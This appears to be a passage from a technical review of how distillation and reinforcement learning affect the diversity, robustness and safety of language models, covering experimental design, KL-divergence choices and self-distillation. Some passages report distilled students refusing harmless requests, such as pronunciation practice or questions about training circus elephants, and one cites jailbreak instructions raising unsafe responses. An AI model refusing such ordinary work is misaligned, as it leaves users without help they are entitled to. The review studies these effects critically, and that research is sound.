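The distilled model did better on every test, which is a good reason to distil for a developer who can use R1's outputs. It is much weaker evidence that imitation is the better training method, because the distilled model also gained knowledge from a far larger model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, had already been through large-scale RL, and scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The RL model had to find every solution itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a student gained coverage from a strong teacher but not from one that added no new knowledge, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

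The two runs also differed in other ways. The RL run took more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts each, or over 5 million attempts in total, while the distilled model made two or three passes over its 800,000 examples. Those examples also covered tasks such as writing, which the RL run left out. DeepSeek reports only one model per method and gives no error bars for this comparison. It also reports no measure of diversity or robustness.

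### The base model and the questions

RL must be able to improve the base model. Otherwise the RL arm may keep its diversity only because it learned little, as most of the RL-only Olmo models did. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Before paying for anything else, the team can use a short pilot run to check whether accuracy rises.

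The questions need answers that a program can check, and the team should split them into three sets for training, choosing checkpoints and final testing. Each test question also needs a few perturbed versions with newly checked answers. The team should also test each model on a few unrelated tasks, including harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, to see what it lost during training.

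For the main experiment, the training set should contain only questions that the base model solves at least once in, say, 64 attempts. On harder questions, the teacher would supply solutions that the base model could not have found by itself, which is the problem with DeepSeek's comparison. The team can add those questions in a second experiment to measure how much the teacher's extra knowledge helps.

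### What each arm isolates

All the arms use the same base model and training questions. Both SFT arms use only correct responses, with the same number per question.

| Arm | What it learns from | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing further | – | The starting level on every measure |
| Teacher SFT | The teacher's traces | Base | The whole effect of distillation by imitation |
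| Self-SFT | The base model's own correct answers, sampled before training | Teacher SFT | The effect of the teacher's text, as opposed to fine-tuning in general |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own text, scored by the teacher | Teacher SFT | The effect of practising on its own text with the same teacher |
| RL | Its own attempts, scored by an answer checker | Self-SFT | The effect of fresh attempts and of learning from failures |
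| Distillation, then RL | The teacher's traces, then its own attempts | Teacher SFT and RL | Whether RL restores what distillation removed, or removes more |

Some of these comparisons change more than one variable. On-policy distillation usually changes both which model generates the text and the loss, from forward to reverse KL, so the team should also run it with forward KL. Self-SFT and RL differ in how recently the responses were generated and in whether failed responses affect training. Running a version of self-SFT that generates new responses at the start of each epoch would separate these two effects.

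Chen and colleagues came closest to this design in their study of forgetting, but they did not measure diversity.

Another arm worth adding is SFT on the RL model's own correct responses. This teacher has the same size and starting point as the student, and everything it has learned since then came from RL on these questions. If the student is as varied and robust as the RL model, imitation by itself does not reduce diversity or robustness. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran this check for forgetting, the student did as well as the RL model.

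### Measuring the teacher

A student may give narrow answers because its teacher did, or because training lost variety that the teacher had. Suppose the base model uses three methods on a typical question and the distilled student uses 1.5. If the teacher also uses 1.5, the student inherited its narrowness, and a more varied teacher might help. If the teacher uses 2.8, the loss happened in training, perhaps because the training data had only one trace per question. So the experiment has to run every test on the teacher as well as the students, at the same temperature.

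The same goes for robustness. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions to a set of unsafe questions, R1's share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9% (without the separate filter that DeepSeek recommends). A student of R1 that also produces unsafe responses under these instructions might be no less robust than R1 itself.

The experiment should also measure how diverse the teacher's traces are. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B and then applied RL. These traces had a Vendi Score of 10.95, compared with 13.81 for data generated without a stronger teacher, using several problem-solving approaches. After RL, the model trained on the more varied data had better pass@64 and equal or better single-attempt accuracy. The distilled model's attempts during RL were also wordier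 and more repetitive, so diversity was not the only difference between the two models.

### Why accuracy has to match

A model usually becomes less varied as it gets better at a task, whatever the training method. If the distilled model ends at 80% accuracy and the RL model at 60%, a difference in diversity could come from imitation or from having learned more. The choice of RL algorithm alone can create such an accuracy gap. In Chen and colleagues' study, the larger Llama model gained 60.4 percentage points on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO but only 7.5 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and it forgot almost nothing with either.

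Matching at a single point can also mislead. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT and RL models were comparable when they had learned little of a new task but diverged when they had learned a lot, so matching them only at the low end would have missed the difference. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence, which is a reason to test old abilities directly instead of inferring them from KL.

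The choice of checkpoint within a run matters just as much. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), accuracy on unfamiliar problems peaked early in SFT, while accuracy on familiar ones rose until the end. RL after SFT then restored some of the accuracy on unfamiliar problems but reduced it on familiar ones. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes a similar pattern and concludes that results from one fixed checkpoint are not enough for the comparison.

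The team should save perhaps twenty checkpoints from each run, measure all of them, and plot diversity and robustness against accuracy. It can then compare the arms at several levels of accuracy that all of them reached. It should use the validation questions to pick checkpoints with matching accuracy, because a checkpoint picked for its test score will have scored well partly by luck. If the team has the resources for many runs with different settings, it can compare each method's best trade-offs, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, so that it doesn't judge a whole method by one badly tuned run.

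The arm that combines distillation with RL needs to start RL from several distilled checkpoints, since the best checkpoint after distillation may not be the best one for further training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites work in which high scores after SFT poorly predicted the gains from later RL.

The team should also report compute, because models with equal accuracy can take different amounts of it to train. DeepSeek reports that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, not counting the training of its base model. Developers can ignore that compute if they download R1, but not if they must first train a teacher themselves.

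### Seeds, model families and teachers

Runs that differ only in their random seed will give different results. *DTDD* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation, reports 22.29% accuracy for one seed and an average of 22.75% for that seed and a second, so the two were about 0.9 points apart. Accuracy varied by 5.4 points across the last five checkpoints, so averaging neighbouring checkpoints would help at least as much as adding a seed. Three seeds per arm is a sensible minimum, with each run plotted separately because three are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

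Results from one pairing of student and teacher may not hold for others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Gemma student on traces from the same Qwen teacher, and the Gemma student forgot across a much wider range of tasks. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the Qwen student and its teacher. But the Gemma model had already been tuned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma may also have had more abilities to lose. A cleaner test would use base models from two families as students, with a teacher from each family.

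With two teachers, each family needs two runs of every arm that uses a teacher, plus one of self-SFT and one of RL. That makes eight runs per family for each seed, or 48 for two families and three seeds. Few academic groups can afford this with 32-billion-parameter models. Running the full design on smaller models, provided RL improves them, would be better than running one seed of each arm on a large model.

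### Contamination

A model can answer test questions from memory if they appear in its training data. Distillation can also leak test solutions, because a teacher that memorised one may reproduce it in its traces. The team should therefore search both the prompts and the traces for overlap with the test.

Searches miss paraphrases, so the test should also include questions published after all the models finished training. DeepSeek did this with AIME 2025, on which R1 solved 75% of the problems it attempted, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024. The perturbed questions provide another check. If the base model also does worse on them, they may be harder or it may have memorised the originals, so every other arm's loss should be compared with the base model's.

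The base model may also have learned from other models before the experiment began. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces, it repeated its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The RL version solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, while the instruction-tuned version solved 7.9%.

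### Error bars over questions

Sampling many responses to each question does not make up for having few questions. With $n$ questions and $m$ responses to each, the standard error of a model's accuracy satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the success rate between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between responses to the same question. Extra responses shrink only the second term.

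AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so however many responses are sampled per problem, the standard errors in DeepSeek's comparison could be as large as 9 points for the RL model and 8 for the distilled one. If the errors are that large and the two results are treated as independent, the 25.6-point gap between the models would be about twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

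Both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would be more precise. The simplest is a bootstrap, in which the team draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every model's responses to each drawn question together, and recalculates the difference between two arms. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. This interval covers only uncertainty about the questions, so the team also needs to report the spread between seeds.

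### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The team calculates three quantities for each trained model:

- Excess similarity is the model's similarity to the teacher minus that of a control student at the same accuracy, trained on an unrelated teacher's traces. In a design with two teachers, each one's students can serve as controls for the other.
- Diversity lost is the percentage fall from the base model in the effective number of methods among correct answers. The team counts only questions that every model solved at least eight times, and uses eight correct answers from each.
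- Accuracy lost under perturbation is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the perturbed ones.

| | Base | Teacher | RL, end of run | Distilled, early checkpoint | Distilled, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 88% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on perturbed questions | 36% | 82% | 54% | 51% | 68% |
| Methods among correct answers | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.95 |
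| Similarity to the teacher (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Control student's similarity | – | – | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| **Excess similarity** | – | – | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Diversity lost** | – | – | 20% | 22% | 35% |
| **Accuracy lost under perturbation** | 4 points | 6 points | 6 points | 9 points | 12 points |

At the end of training, the distilled model has lost 35% of the base model's diversity, and the RL model has lost 20%. The distilled model also loses twice as many points as the RL model under perturbation. A team that looked only at the finished models would conclude that imitation reduces both diversity and robustness.

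At 60% accuracy, the gap in diversity shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2. The gap under perturbation falls from 6 points to 3, and excess similarity hardly changes. So the student copies its teacher at both stages and may be somewhat more fragile, but nearly all its extra loss of diversity came as its accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. The RL model never reached 80%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have lost as much diversity by that point.

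Even the remaining 3 points may be noise. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.4 from question to question. The 95% interval then runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points. With 2,000 questions, it would run from 1.2 to 4.8.

A single combined score would hide the differences between the models. If the team averages accuracy, the percentage of diversity kept and the percentage of accuracy kept under perturbation, all three models score 76.7: the RL model with (60 + 80 + 90)/3, the finished distilled model with (80 + 65 + 85)/3, and the original base model with (40 + 100 + 90)/3. Different weights would break the tie, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of weights.

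### What developers should disclose

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper from April, asks developers to report this kind of loss routinely. Its target is the assumption that a student which matches its teacher's main score has kept the abilities behind that score. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection": training constrains only the teacher outputs that it uses, and everything else can drift. For an ability $c$, such as calibration or variety, the loss is

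$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\left[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi_c$ is a measurement of the ability in the teacher $T$ and the student $S$, $d_c$ is the distance between the two measurements, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs chosen to stress that ability.

Wang lists nine kinds of loss, including robustness, privacy, citation of evidence and the boundary between refusing too much and too little. Developers would not have to measure them all. They would pick those that matter for the intended use and publish a short "Distillation Loss Statement" with eight items. For the finished student in the invented example, it might look like this:

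| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Showing school pupils different ways to solve a problem |
| Primary metric | 80% accuracy (teacher: 88%) |
| Critical abilities beyond the metric | Variety of correct methods; coping with reworded problems |
| Preservation targets | Four teacher traces per question |
| Stress distributions | Perturbed versions of the test questions |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | 12 points lost under perturbation (teacher: 6); 1.95 methods (teacher: 2.00); calibration not measured |
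| Accepted losses | The small fall in methods |
| Deployment implication | Teachers should check answers to unusually worded problems |

The central argument is sound. The most useful item in the statement is the one for unmeasured losses, because it would keep readers from assuming that a loss left unmentioned did not occur. Wang also answers the obvious objections sensibly. A low-risk product needs only a brief statement, and if a teacher returns only text, developers can still sample it repeatedly and compare its behaviour with the student's.

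The evidence for the need is weaker. Wang ran no new experiments and relies on studies of particular losses, such as one in which attacks caused distilled code models to lose up to 285% more performance than their teachers. These studies show that large losses can occur, but they don't measure how often. Wang also sorts 50 papers by type of evidence, but describes the list as representative rather than systematic.

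A more serious weakness is that the proposal measures loss only against the teacher. In the example, the student uses 1.95 methods and its teacher 2.00, so the statement would show almost no loss of diversity. The student uses 35% fewer methods than the base model, which used 3.00, but a developer choosing between distillation and RL would not learn this from the statement. The formula also doesn't distinguish a rise in diversity from a fall. If $d_c$ is a simple difference in the number of methods, the early checkpoint has a loss of 0.34 and the finished model 0.05, although the early checkpoint is more varied. Wang asks developers to separate harmful losses from intended changes, but that relies on the developers' explanation.

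Wang deliberately sets no thresholds, arguing that a calibration gap that is harmless in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. That is reasonable, but it leaves developers free to report only the abilities their student happened to keep. The statement would be much harder to game if developers named the abilities and tests before training, and if they reported results for the base model and, where one exists, an RL-trained model of equal accuracy alongside the teacher, with error bars for each.

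## Training choices that change how much is lost

A developer distilling a model has to choose the training traces, the loss, which model writes the training text, and whether to use reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards. Each choice can change how much diversity the student keeps. Researchers know much less about how these choices affect robustness, because most of the experiments below measured only diversity, entropy or accuracy on familiar kinds of question. The main exceptions are a study of varied training solutions, which included unfamiliar tasks, and a study of safety training, which checked whether models kept their general abilities.

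### Several traces per prompt

The simplest way to show a student more of its teacher's variety is to sample several responses per prompt. Cui and Pei compared one, three and five responses per question on biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. They weighted the responses equally in the loss.

| Responses per question | Similarity to the correct answer | Match with the teacher's variability (R²) | Variance between students |
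|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.109 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.353 | 0.138 | 0.017 |

With five responses, the students' answers were closer in meaning to the correct ones, and their variability matched the teacher's about twice as well. The match was still weak, and a model fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151. Cui and Pei say that extra responses make separately trained students more consistent with each other, but the values in the last column rise slightly.

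Using five responses per question also means generating and training on five times as much text, so the gains may come from quantity rather than variety. Cui and Pei's evidence that a single response narrows the student is mixed. When they trained 20 students on identical teacher outputs, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's did.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* compares two fine-tuning sets of equal size, each containing 7,408 correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had generated itself. One set had a single solution to each of 7,408 questions, and the other had 16 solutions to each of 463 questions. After fine-tuning and then RL, the model trained on the second set did better at every number of attempts, by about 7% on average. For a developer training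 on a fixed number of solutions, this favours more solutions to fewer questions.

The two sets of solutions probably differed in quality as well. For the varied solutions, the researchers took problem-solving strategies from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler parts. Each prompt described one strategy and gave four worked examples. The model wrote 128 attempts for each question and strategy, a program removed the wrong ones, and a reward model chose the attempt that followed the strategy best. The single solutions came from ordinary sampling and were only checked for correctness.

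This procedure takes a lot of compute, since applying 16 strategies to all 7,473 questions in the original collection requires about 15 million attempts. But ordinary sampling may not produce the same variety, even from a stronger model. The QwQ-32B traces described earlier were less varied, by Vendi Score, than these strategy-guided solutions. QwQ-32B did not receive the strategy prompts, though, which might have made its traces more varied too.

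Variety helped only when the solutions were correct. In another experiment, the training solutions used different strategies but reached wrong answers. After RL, models trained on them did worse on all six mathematics tests than a model trained by RL alone, and adding more strategies did not help. A developer therefore has to filter solutions for correctness before diversifying them.

### Several teachers

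The evidence for using several teachers is more indirect. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning on responses from more sources was associated with a smaller initial loss of diversity, but later training removed the advantage. The choice of teachers matters more than their number. Zucchet and Linderman cite Li and others (2026), who found that teachers trained with the same pipeline give nearly identical next-token probabilities in the contexts a student visits, even when the teachers differ in size. Using both a large and a small teacher from one family may therefore add little more variety than using just one of them.

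Filtering answers for quality can also remove the variety that comes from using several teachers. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to safety-related prompts from several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and a large Qwen model. A judge compared the answers in pairs and kept those that were both safer and more useful. The student model then rewrote them in its own style. This is a sensible way to get good answers, but a developer who keeps only the best answer to each prompt again has just one trace per prompt.

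### The direction of the KL divergence

If the teacher returns only text, the developer has to use forward KL, because reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities. With access to those probabilities, the developer can choose the divergence and the source of the training text separately.

Published methods often tie the choice of divergence to the choice of which model writes the training text. Over whole responses, minimising reverse KL requires samples from the student, and minimising forward KL requires samples from the teacher. But for single tokens, either divergence can be used on either model's text. Zucchet and Linderman used this to test which choice lowers entropy in on-policy distillation. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with three larger Qwen3 models as teachers, and tried all four combinations of divergence and text source.

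Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the loss. The low entropy of students trained by on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL, and a developer can avoid it by changing the loss while still training on the student's own text.

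Each curve in this experiment comes from a single run. Token entropy does not show whether the students used more methods. The experiment did not test robustness.

The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the student and teacher differ substantially. Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the student's probabilities are already close to the teacher's. Reverse KL can raise entropy if the teacher is very hard to imitate. This happened in their toy model, a single layer that had to learn next-token probabilities for many contexts, but not on average in their language models.

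Developers can also mix the two divergences using the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a weight that runs from 0 for forward KL to 1 for reverse KL. In the toy model, early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the weight increased, but after training had converged, it dropped abruptly at a particular weight. A weight that looks safe in a short pilot run might therefore behave differently in a long one.

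### Diversity-aware reverse KL

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, propose a correction for the overconfidence that reverse KL causes. They separate the target token, $m$, from the rest of the vocabulary. With $\pi$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, as before, reverse KL splits into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\tilde q) + (1-\pi_m)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat q)$$

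The first term compares the target's probability with the total probability of all other tokens. The second compares how the two models divide that total among them.

The weight $1-\pi_m$ creates a shortcut. The student can shrink the second term by becoming more confident in the target, without learning anything about the alternatives. The gradient of the second term with respect to the target's logit is

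$$-\pi_m(1-\pi_m)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat q)$$

This is negative whenever the alternatives do not match, so training keeps pushing the target's logit up even after its probability equals the teacher's. Luong and colleagues replace the weight with a constant, $\gamma$, which removes this push:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\tilde q) + \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat q)$$

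To see the difference in the arithmetic question, suppose the target is "Multiply" and the student already gives it the right probability, but gives "Two" too little and the faulty "Add" too much. The table shows one update that changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Opening | Teacher | Student before | After reverse KL | After diversity-aware reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
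| "Multiply" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| "Two" | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| "Add" | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Reverse KL pushes "Multiply" above the teacher's probability. The new loss gives more to the neglected "Two", though it removes slightly less from "Add".

Luong and colleagues trained two GPT-2 students and one OPT student, all on fixed text, and tested them on five sets of instructions. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer.

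| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Diversity-aware reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, GPT-2 (120 million parameters) | 16.66 | 19.34 | 20.83 |
| ROUGE-L, GPT-2 (340 million) | 19.55 | 20.51 | 21.51 |
| ROUGE-L, OPT (1.3 billion) | 20.91 | 21.07 | 23.11 |
| Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | 0.755 | 0.601 | 0.622 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.325 |

The gain in answer quality is clearer than the gain in diversity, which was measured only in wording. The diversity gain closed only about 14% of the gap between reverse and forward KL on distinct-2, and reverse KL had not reduced diversity in the first place on self-BLEU.

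The loss adds almost no training time, taking 0.58 seconds per step compared with 0.57 for reverse KL. Four of the five test sets came from outside the training collection, which is a mild test of robustness. Luong and colleagues did not report results for reworded or adversarial prompts, and they did not try the loss on text written by the student, where developers most often use reverse KL.

### On-policy distillation

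Agarwal and colleagues proposed on-policy distillation so that training would cover the student's own mistakes. It needs more computation than fine-tuning because the student has to write new text throughout training. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs), while the on-policy stage took about 416 GPU-hours (about 26 hours on 16 GPUs).

Wen and colleagues' baselines also show how much the result depends on the teacher. They fine-tuned three models that accept images and text on a mixture of safety and general data, then used each fine-tuned model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. A separate run used GRPO with a reward model for safety and helpfulness. The table gives the models' average scores on six tests of general ability, such as mathematics with diagrams and questions about pictures.

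| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.2 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 73.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 |

On-policy distillation preserved more general ability than fine-tuning in only one of the three models. The teacher had already lost some of its ability during fine-tuning, and training on the student's text could not make up for that. On MathVista, the test with diagrams, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 74.8 to 69.4 with fine-tuning and to 64.1 with on-policy distillation.

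Training Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO reduced its general ability more than either form of distillation did. Earlier studies found that RL causes little forgetting, but they mostly rewarded correct answers, whereas the reward model here scored safety and helpfulness.

The on-policy student also inherited a weakness in safety. The SIUO test checks whether a model notices danger that depends on the combination of text and image. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68.9 before training, while the fine-tuned teacher and its on-policy student both scored 60.5. In another example, an on-policy student refused to help someone practise pronunciation for an English test because the phrases might be used to target a person. The model had answered the same request normally before training.

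On-policy training exposes the student to what follows its mistakes, but this helps only if the teacher can recover from them. Song and Zheng warn in their survey that it can't always do so.

### When the teacher comes from the student

Self-distillation does not need a stronger teacher. The teacher is the same model given extra information, such as feedback, a worked solution or a set of rules, and the student learns to respond as if it had that information too.

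The extra information tends to make the teacher's outputs less varied, because a model that has seen a worked solution is less likely to try other approaches. According to Zucchet and Linderman, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, June 2026) showed that feedback on the task lowers the diversity of the teacher's outputs and therefore of the student's.

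The loss can compound if the teacher changes along with the student. Suppose the extra information lowers entropy by 10%, and the student matches the teacher exactly in each round. With a frozen teacher, the student's entropy falls by 10% in the first round and then stays constant. If each new student becomes the next teacher, only 12% of the original entropy remains after 20 rounds.

Zucchet and Linderman tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed when the current student served as the teacher, but not when the teacher was a running average of the student's weights that kept 95% of its old value at each update. This average behaved much like a frozen teacher. Reverse KL caused a collapse even with the averaged teacher, but an equal mixture of the two divergences did not.

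To save computation, developers often compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If they combine all the other tokens into one, comparing fewer tokens raises entropy. If they drop the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the number of tokens compared makes little difference. These findings apply when the student's probabilities determine which tokens to compare.

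As long as entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings. This suggests that a developer can prevent the collapse with little loss of accuracy, although each setting had only one run. Zucchet and Linderman also point out that one self-distillation paper, by Shenfeld and others, reports using reverse KL, while its code uses forward KL. A developer who followed the paper instead of the code could get a model with much less varied outputs.

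### A teacher that reads safety rules

Wen and colleagues gave the teacher a constitution (a written set of safety principles) and trained the student to behave safely without seeing it. They first tried ordinary self-distillation with reverse KL on Qwen3-VL-4B. A judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no overall difference. The student won 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. Its answers also became shorter and less varied.

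The constitution had made the teacher itself brief and cautious, and reverse KL reinforced the change. The student was not copying the constitution, since its responses shared very few words with it. When asked about techniques for training circus elephants, the original model explained them and criticised the cruelty involved, while the distilled model opened with a refusal. Adding forward KL at the tokens where the teacher was uncertain preserved more helpfulness, at 45.9%, but safety fell back to 50.8%.

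Their remedy, COPSD, recalibrates the teacher before distillation by fine-tuning it for two epochs with the constitution in its prompt. For general questions, the training answers are the model's own ordinary ones. For safety questions, they are the rewritten answers from frontier models, sampled to match the model's usual range of lengths. This trains the teacher to follow the constitution without changing how it normally writes.

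The researchers then compared three teacher setups on the same training data. The third used the original model for prompts without the constitution and the recalibrated model for prompts with it.

| Teacher | Safety, win rate | Helpfulness, win rate | SIUO safety | VLGuard safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 92.6 |
| Recalibrated model | 77.8 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
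| Both | 49.8 | 46.9 | 56.9 | 75.5 |

The recalibrated teacher produced a far more helpful student. Combining the teachers gave the worst safety results, so two teachers are not always better than one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the original model held the student back from moving towards the safer one.

The safety gain is less certain than it appears from the win rate. On all four tests with absolute safety scores, including the two in the table, the recalibrated teacher's student did worse than the original teacher's student. The original teacher's student probably owed some of its safety to refusing too much, but a fall of more than 11 points on VLGuard is still a real loss. GPT-5.4 and the large Qwen model, which judged the win rates, had also supplied answers for the recalibration, so they may have favoured a style close to their own.

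One of the paper's examples supports this doubt. A user asks whether an object in a picture could promote illegal drug use. The original model correctly identifies an anarchy symbol and answers no. The COPSD model does not recognise the symbol and suggests calling poison control. Wen and colleagues present the COPSD model's answer as the better one.

Training the teacher for five epochs instead of two cut the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%. The five-epoch teacher still wrote fairly long answers with high entropy, but its student's diversity collapsed, so the teacher's entropy is not enough to predict what the student will keep. Leaving the model's own answers out of the recalibration barely affected safety but lowered the student's MathVista score from 72.7 to 64.6. With those answers included, the student averaged 75.2 on the six general tests, close to the original model's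 76.2. Recalibration is one of the few remedies with evidence on both diversity and the retention of other abilities.

Self-distillation can harm robustness on reasoning tasks. Wen and colleagues cite *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) for the finding that a teacher with richer information can train the student to stop expressing uncertainty. The student's reasoning becomes compressed and overconfident, and the student does worse on unfamiliar problems. Wen and colleagues also describe students that refer to a reference solution they cannot see, because they learned to do so from a teacher that could see it.

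### Reinforcement learning after distillation

RL after distillation can correct a student's own mistakes, but how much it can change depends on the alternatives that the student still considers. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data* explains this with the size of a single update. If a student gives one token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, an update on that token changes its probability by roughly

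$$\eta A\,\epsilon^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the attempt was than expected. If the probability is spread evenly over $N$ tokens, the change is roughly

$$\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Suppose a distilled student opens with "Multiply" 99% of the time, and this leads to a wrong answer. The RL penalty will lower the probability of "Multiply" less than a thousandth as much as it would if the student were equally likely to open with "Multiply" or "Two". In the second case, most of the lost probability would also move to "Two", the other likely option. This may help explain why Chu and colleagues could not use RL to repair a model that had overfitted to its training rule.

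The study tested whether varied fine-tuning preserves coverage during the RL stage. The table gives average pass@64 on six mathematics tests. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions without asking for different strategies.

| Fine-tuning before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| STaR | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 strategies per question | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 strategies per question | 48.2 | 47.6 |

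RL reduced coverage when the model had no fine-tuning or only STaR, but not with 16 strategies. The mid-training study suggests that 16 worked well because the RL algorithm compared 16 attempts at a time, enough to include most of the strategies. In a second model, which used groups of eight attempts, eight strategies did at least as well as larger numbers. However, the differences in the table are small, and the reported errors come from repeated testing, not repeated training.

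The effects also differed between easy and hard tests, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, RL alone lowered pass@64 from 87.8% to 83.4%. The 64-strategy model's score fell from 88.9% to 86.3%, so varied fine-tuning reduced the loss but did not prevent it. On AIME 2025, a much harder test, RL alone raised coverage from 12.8% to 16.9%.

RL also taught the models to combine strategies. For the model with 16 strategies, a language model judged one solution to each AIME 2024 problem. Before RL, 23.3% of the solutions (seven of 30) used more than one strategy, and afterwards 56.7% (17 of 30) did. This does not necessarily mean that the solutions varied more, because a model could combine the same strategies every time.

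These results come from fine-tuning on a model's own solutions, so they may not apply to students of a stronger teacher. The study's only such student, trained on the QwQ-32B traces, ended with lower coverage. In Olmo 3, RL slightly raised diversity in the line trained on traces and lowered it in the line trained on broad data, so RL after distillation does not affect diversity consistently.

The study also tested the models on MuSR, a set of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. On questions about assigning people to tasks, the original model scored 25.7%, and RL alone lowered this to 23.5%. The models that had learned 32 or 64 strategies before RL scored about 39%, although all their training had been in mathematics. They also scored about four points higher than RL alone on murder mysteries, and about the same on questions about where objects were. The published comparison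 shows that varied training can improve transfer to new tasks. It includes no student of a stronger teacher, so it doesn't show whether varied training would repair the damage from distillation by imitation.
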